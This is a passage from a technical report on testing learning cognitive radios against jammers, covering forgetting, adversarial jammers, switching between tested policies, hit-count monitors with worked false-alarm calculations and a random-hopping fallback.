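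To measure forgetting, testers can let the policy learn against jammers 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and after each stage test a frozen copy against all the earlier jammers. If success against jammer 1 falls from 98% to 60% after the policy has learned jammer 2, the average over the latest engagements won't show it, because those engagements were against jammer 2.

### Testing the learning process

Haigh wants testers to validate the learning process because the model changes after deployment. They would measure, among other things, how much data the system needs, how fast it learns, how well it handles unexpected conditions and whether it can estimate its own confidence. For a radio, each trial would then cover the whole response to a new jammer, and testers would record how far delivery falls, how long it takes to recover and what the radio has forgotten by the end.

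This follows from letting a policy learn, but it means testing takes much longer, especially for slow learners, which are also less useful. On real hardware, 300 trials against each jammer would take 100 hours for a radar that needs 20 minutes to learn, and 11 minutes for one that needs 2.2 seconds (own calculation).

In the field, the enemy supplies part of the training data, so a learning process that does well against a varied set of jammers may still fail against one that deliberately teaches it a bad habit. Testers can check for this by training a jammer against the learning radio, resetting the radio to the same starting state before each attempt. They should reward the jammer for damage in the last part of the engagement, so that it can behave harmlessly at first if that helps it do more damage later.

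Testing the learning process also doesn't establish that the current policy is safe. A process that produces a good policy 99 times in 100 still leaves some radios with a bad one. Testers therefore need to check individual policies too, for example by freezing copies at several points during learning and attacking each one.

One compromise is to let a copy of the policy learn in the background while the tested version controls the radio. Engineers test the copy between missions and deploy it only if it passes. Recorded mission data can't show how the jammer would have responded to the copy, so the test has to use a jammer that reacts to the copy's actions.

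A second compromise limits the damage any learned policy can do. Suppose a radio with 16 channels follows its learning policy in a random 20% of slots and hops uniformly in the other 80%. Even if the jammer hits every learned choice, the radio still gets through in $0.8\times 93.75\%=75\%$ of slots (own calculation). This guarantee holds whatever the policy has learned, so it needs no new test after each update. However, the radio gets only a fifth of the benefit of learning.

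Another option is for the radio to learn only which of several tested policies to use. Shea concluded that GatorWings probably needed more exploration and such a switching system to cope with rapid changes. Testers would still have to attack the switching rule, because a jammer may be able to make the radio choose the wrong policy.

### Monitors and a fallback

Whether the policy is frozen or learning, the radio needs a way to notice that it has stopped working. A monitor can count the jammed slots and switch to uniform random hopping when there are too many. Suppose acceptance tests with 16 channels found that the jammer hits the learned policy in 2% of slots. Random hopping would get hit in 6.25%. The monitor counts hits in successive blocks of 100 slots, which last one second each, and sounds an alarm if a block contains at least $k$ hits. If hits are independent, the chance of a false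 alarm in one block is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\,0.02^i\,0.98^{100-i}$$

The table shows how the threshold changes the results (own calculation):

| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm within one block if the true hit rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hits | 1 minute | 94% |
| 8 hits | 18 minutes | 79% |
| 10 hits | 8 hours | 55% |

All three thresholds would almost certainly detect a hit rate of 30% in the first full block. False alarms do little harm here, because random hopping works nearly as well as the learned policy. If each alarm leads to one minute of random hopping, a threshold of 8 lowers average delivery by only about 0.2 percentage points, while a threshold of 6 lowers it by 2 points (own calculation). A threshold of 10 is sensible because it still detects a 10% hit rate after about two seconds on average.

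A second monitor can catch smaller problems by counting hits in blocks of 1,000 slots. With an alarm at 63 hits, just above the number expected from random hopping, false alarms would be extremely rare. If the true hit rate rose to 8%, the alarm would sound within one block about 98% of the time (own calculation). Hits tend to cluster, so testers should check the false-alarm and detection rates on long recorded runs before relying on them.

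A jammer can set off the alarm deliberately, for example by blocking acknowledgements, but this only makes the radio switch to random hopping, which uses no feedback. Forged acknowledgements are more dangerous because they could hide real hits from the monitor, so the radio has to authenticate every acknowledgement. The transmitter and receiver also have to switch together, even if jamming blocks the message telling them to. They could agree in advance to start random hopping at the next full second whenever they lose contact.

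Deciding when to switch back is harder. While the radio is hopping at random, it learns little about how the jammer would respond to the other policy. A simple rule can also make radios switch back and forth repeatedly, as Zylinium's did in one match that Embedded Intelligence Research analysed. They expanded from 7 to 17 MHz when the weakest network rose above 75% of its threshold, and shrank again when it fell below 75%. Their own expansion probably pushed the weakest network back down.

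One solution is to double the time in fallback after each alarm, from one minute to two, then four. A jammer that attacked every time the radio left fallback could then cause at most nine alarms in eight hours. In each attack, the radio would lose about a second of transmission before the alarm sounded (own calculation). Losing one second may be too much for an urgent message, so the radio should send urgent messages with random hopping from the start.

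The fallback needs its own monitor. With 16 channels and blind jamming, 18 or more hits in 100 slots of random hopping would happen by chance about once in six hours (own calculation). If it happens repeatedly, the jammer can probably follow hops within a slot, cover several channels at once or predict the secret hopping sequence. Switching policies won't fix any of these, so the radio should alert its operator, who can change the secret, move the radio or use another link.
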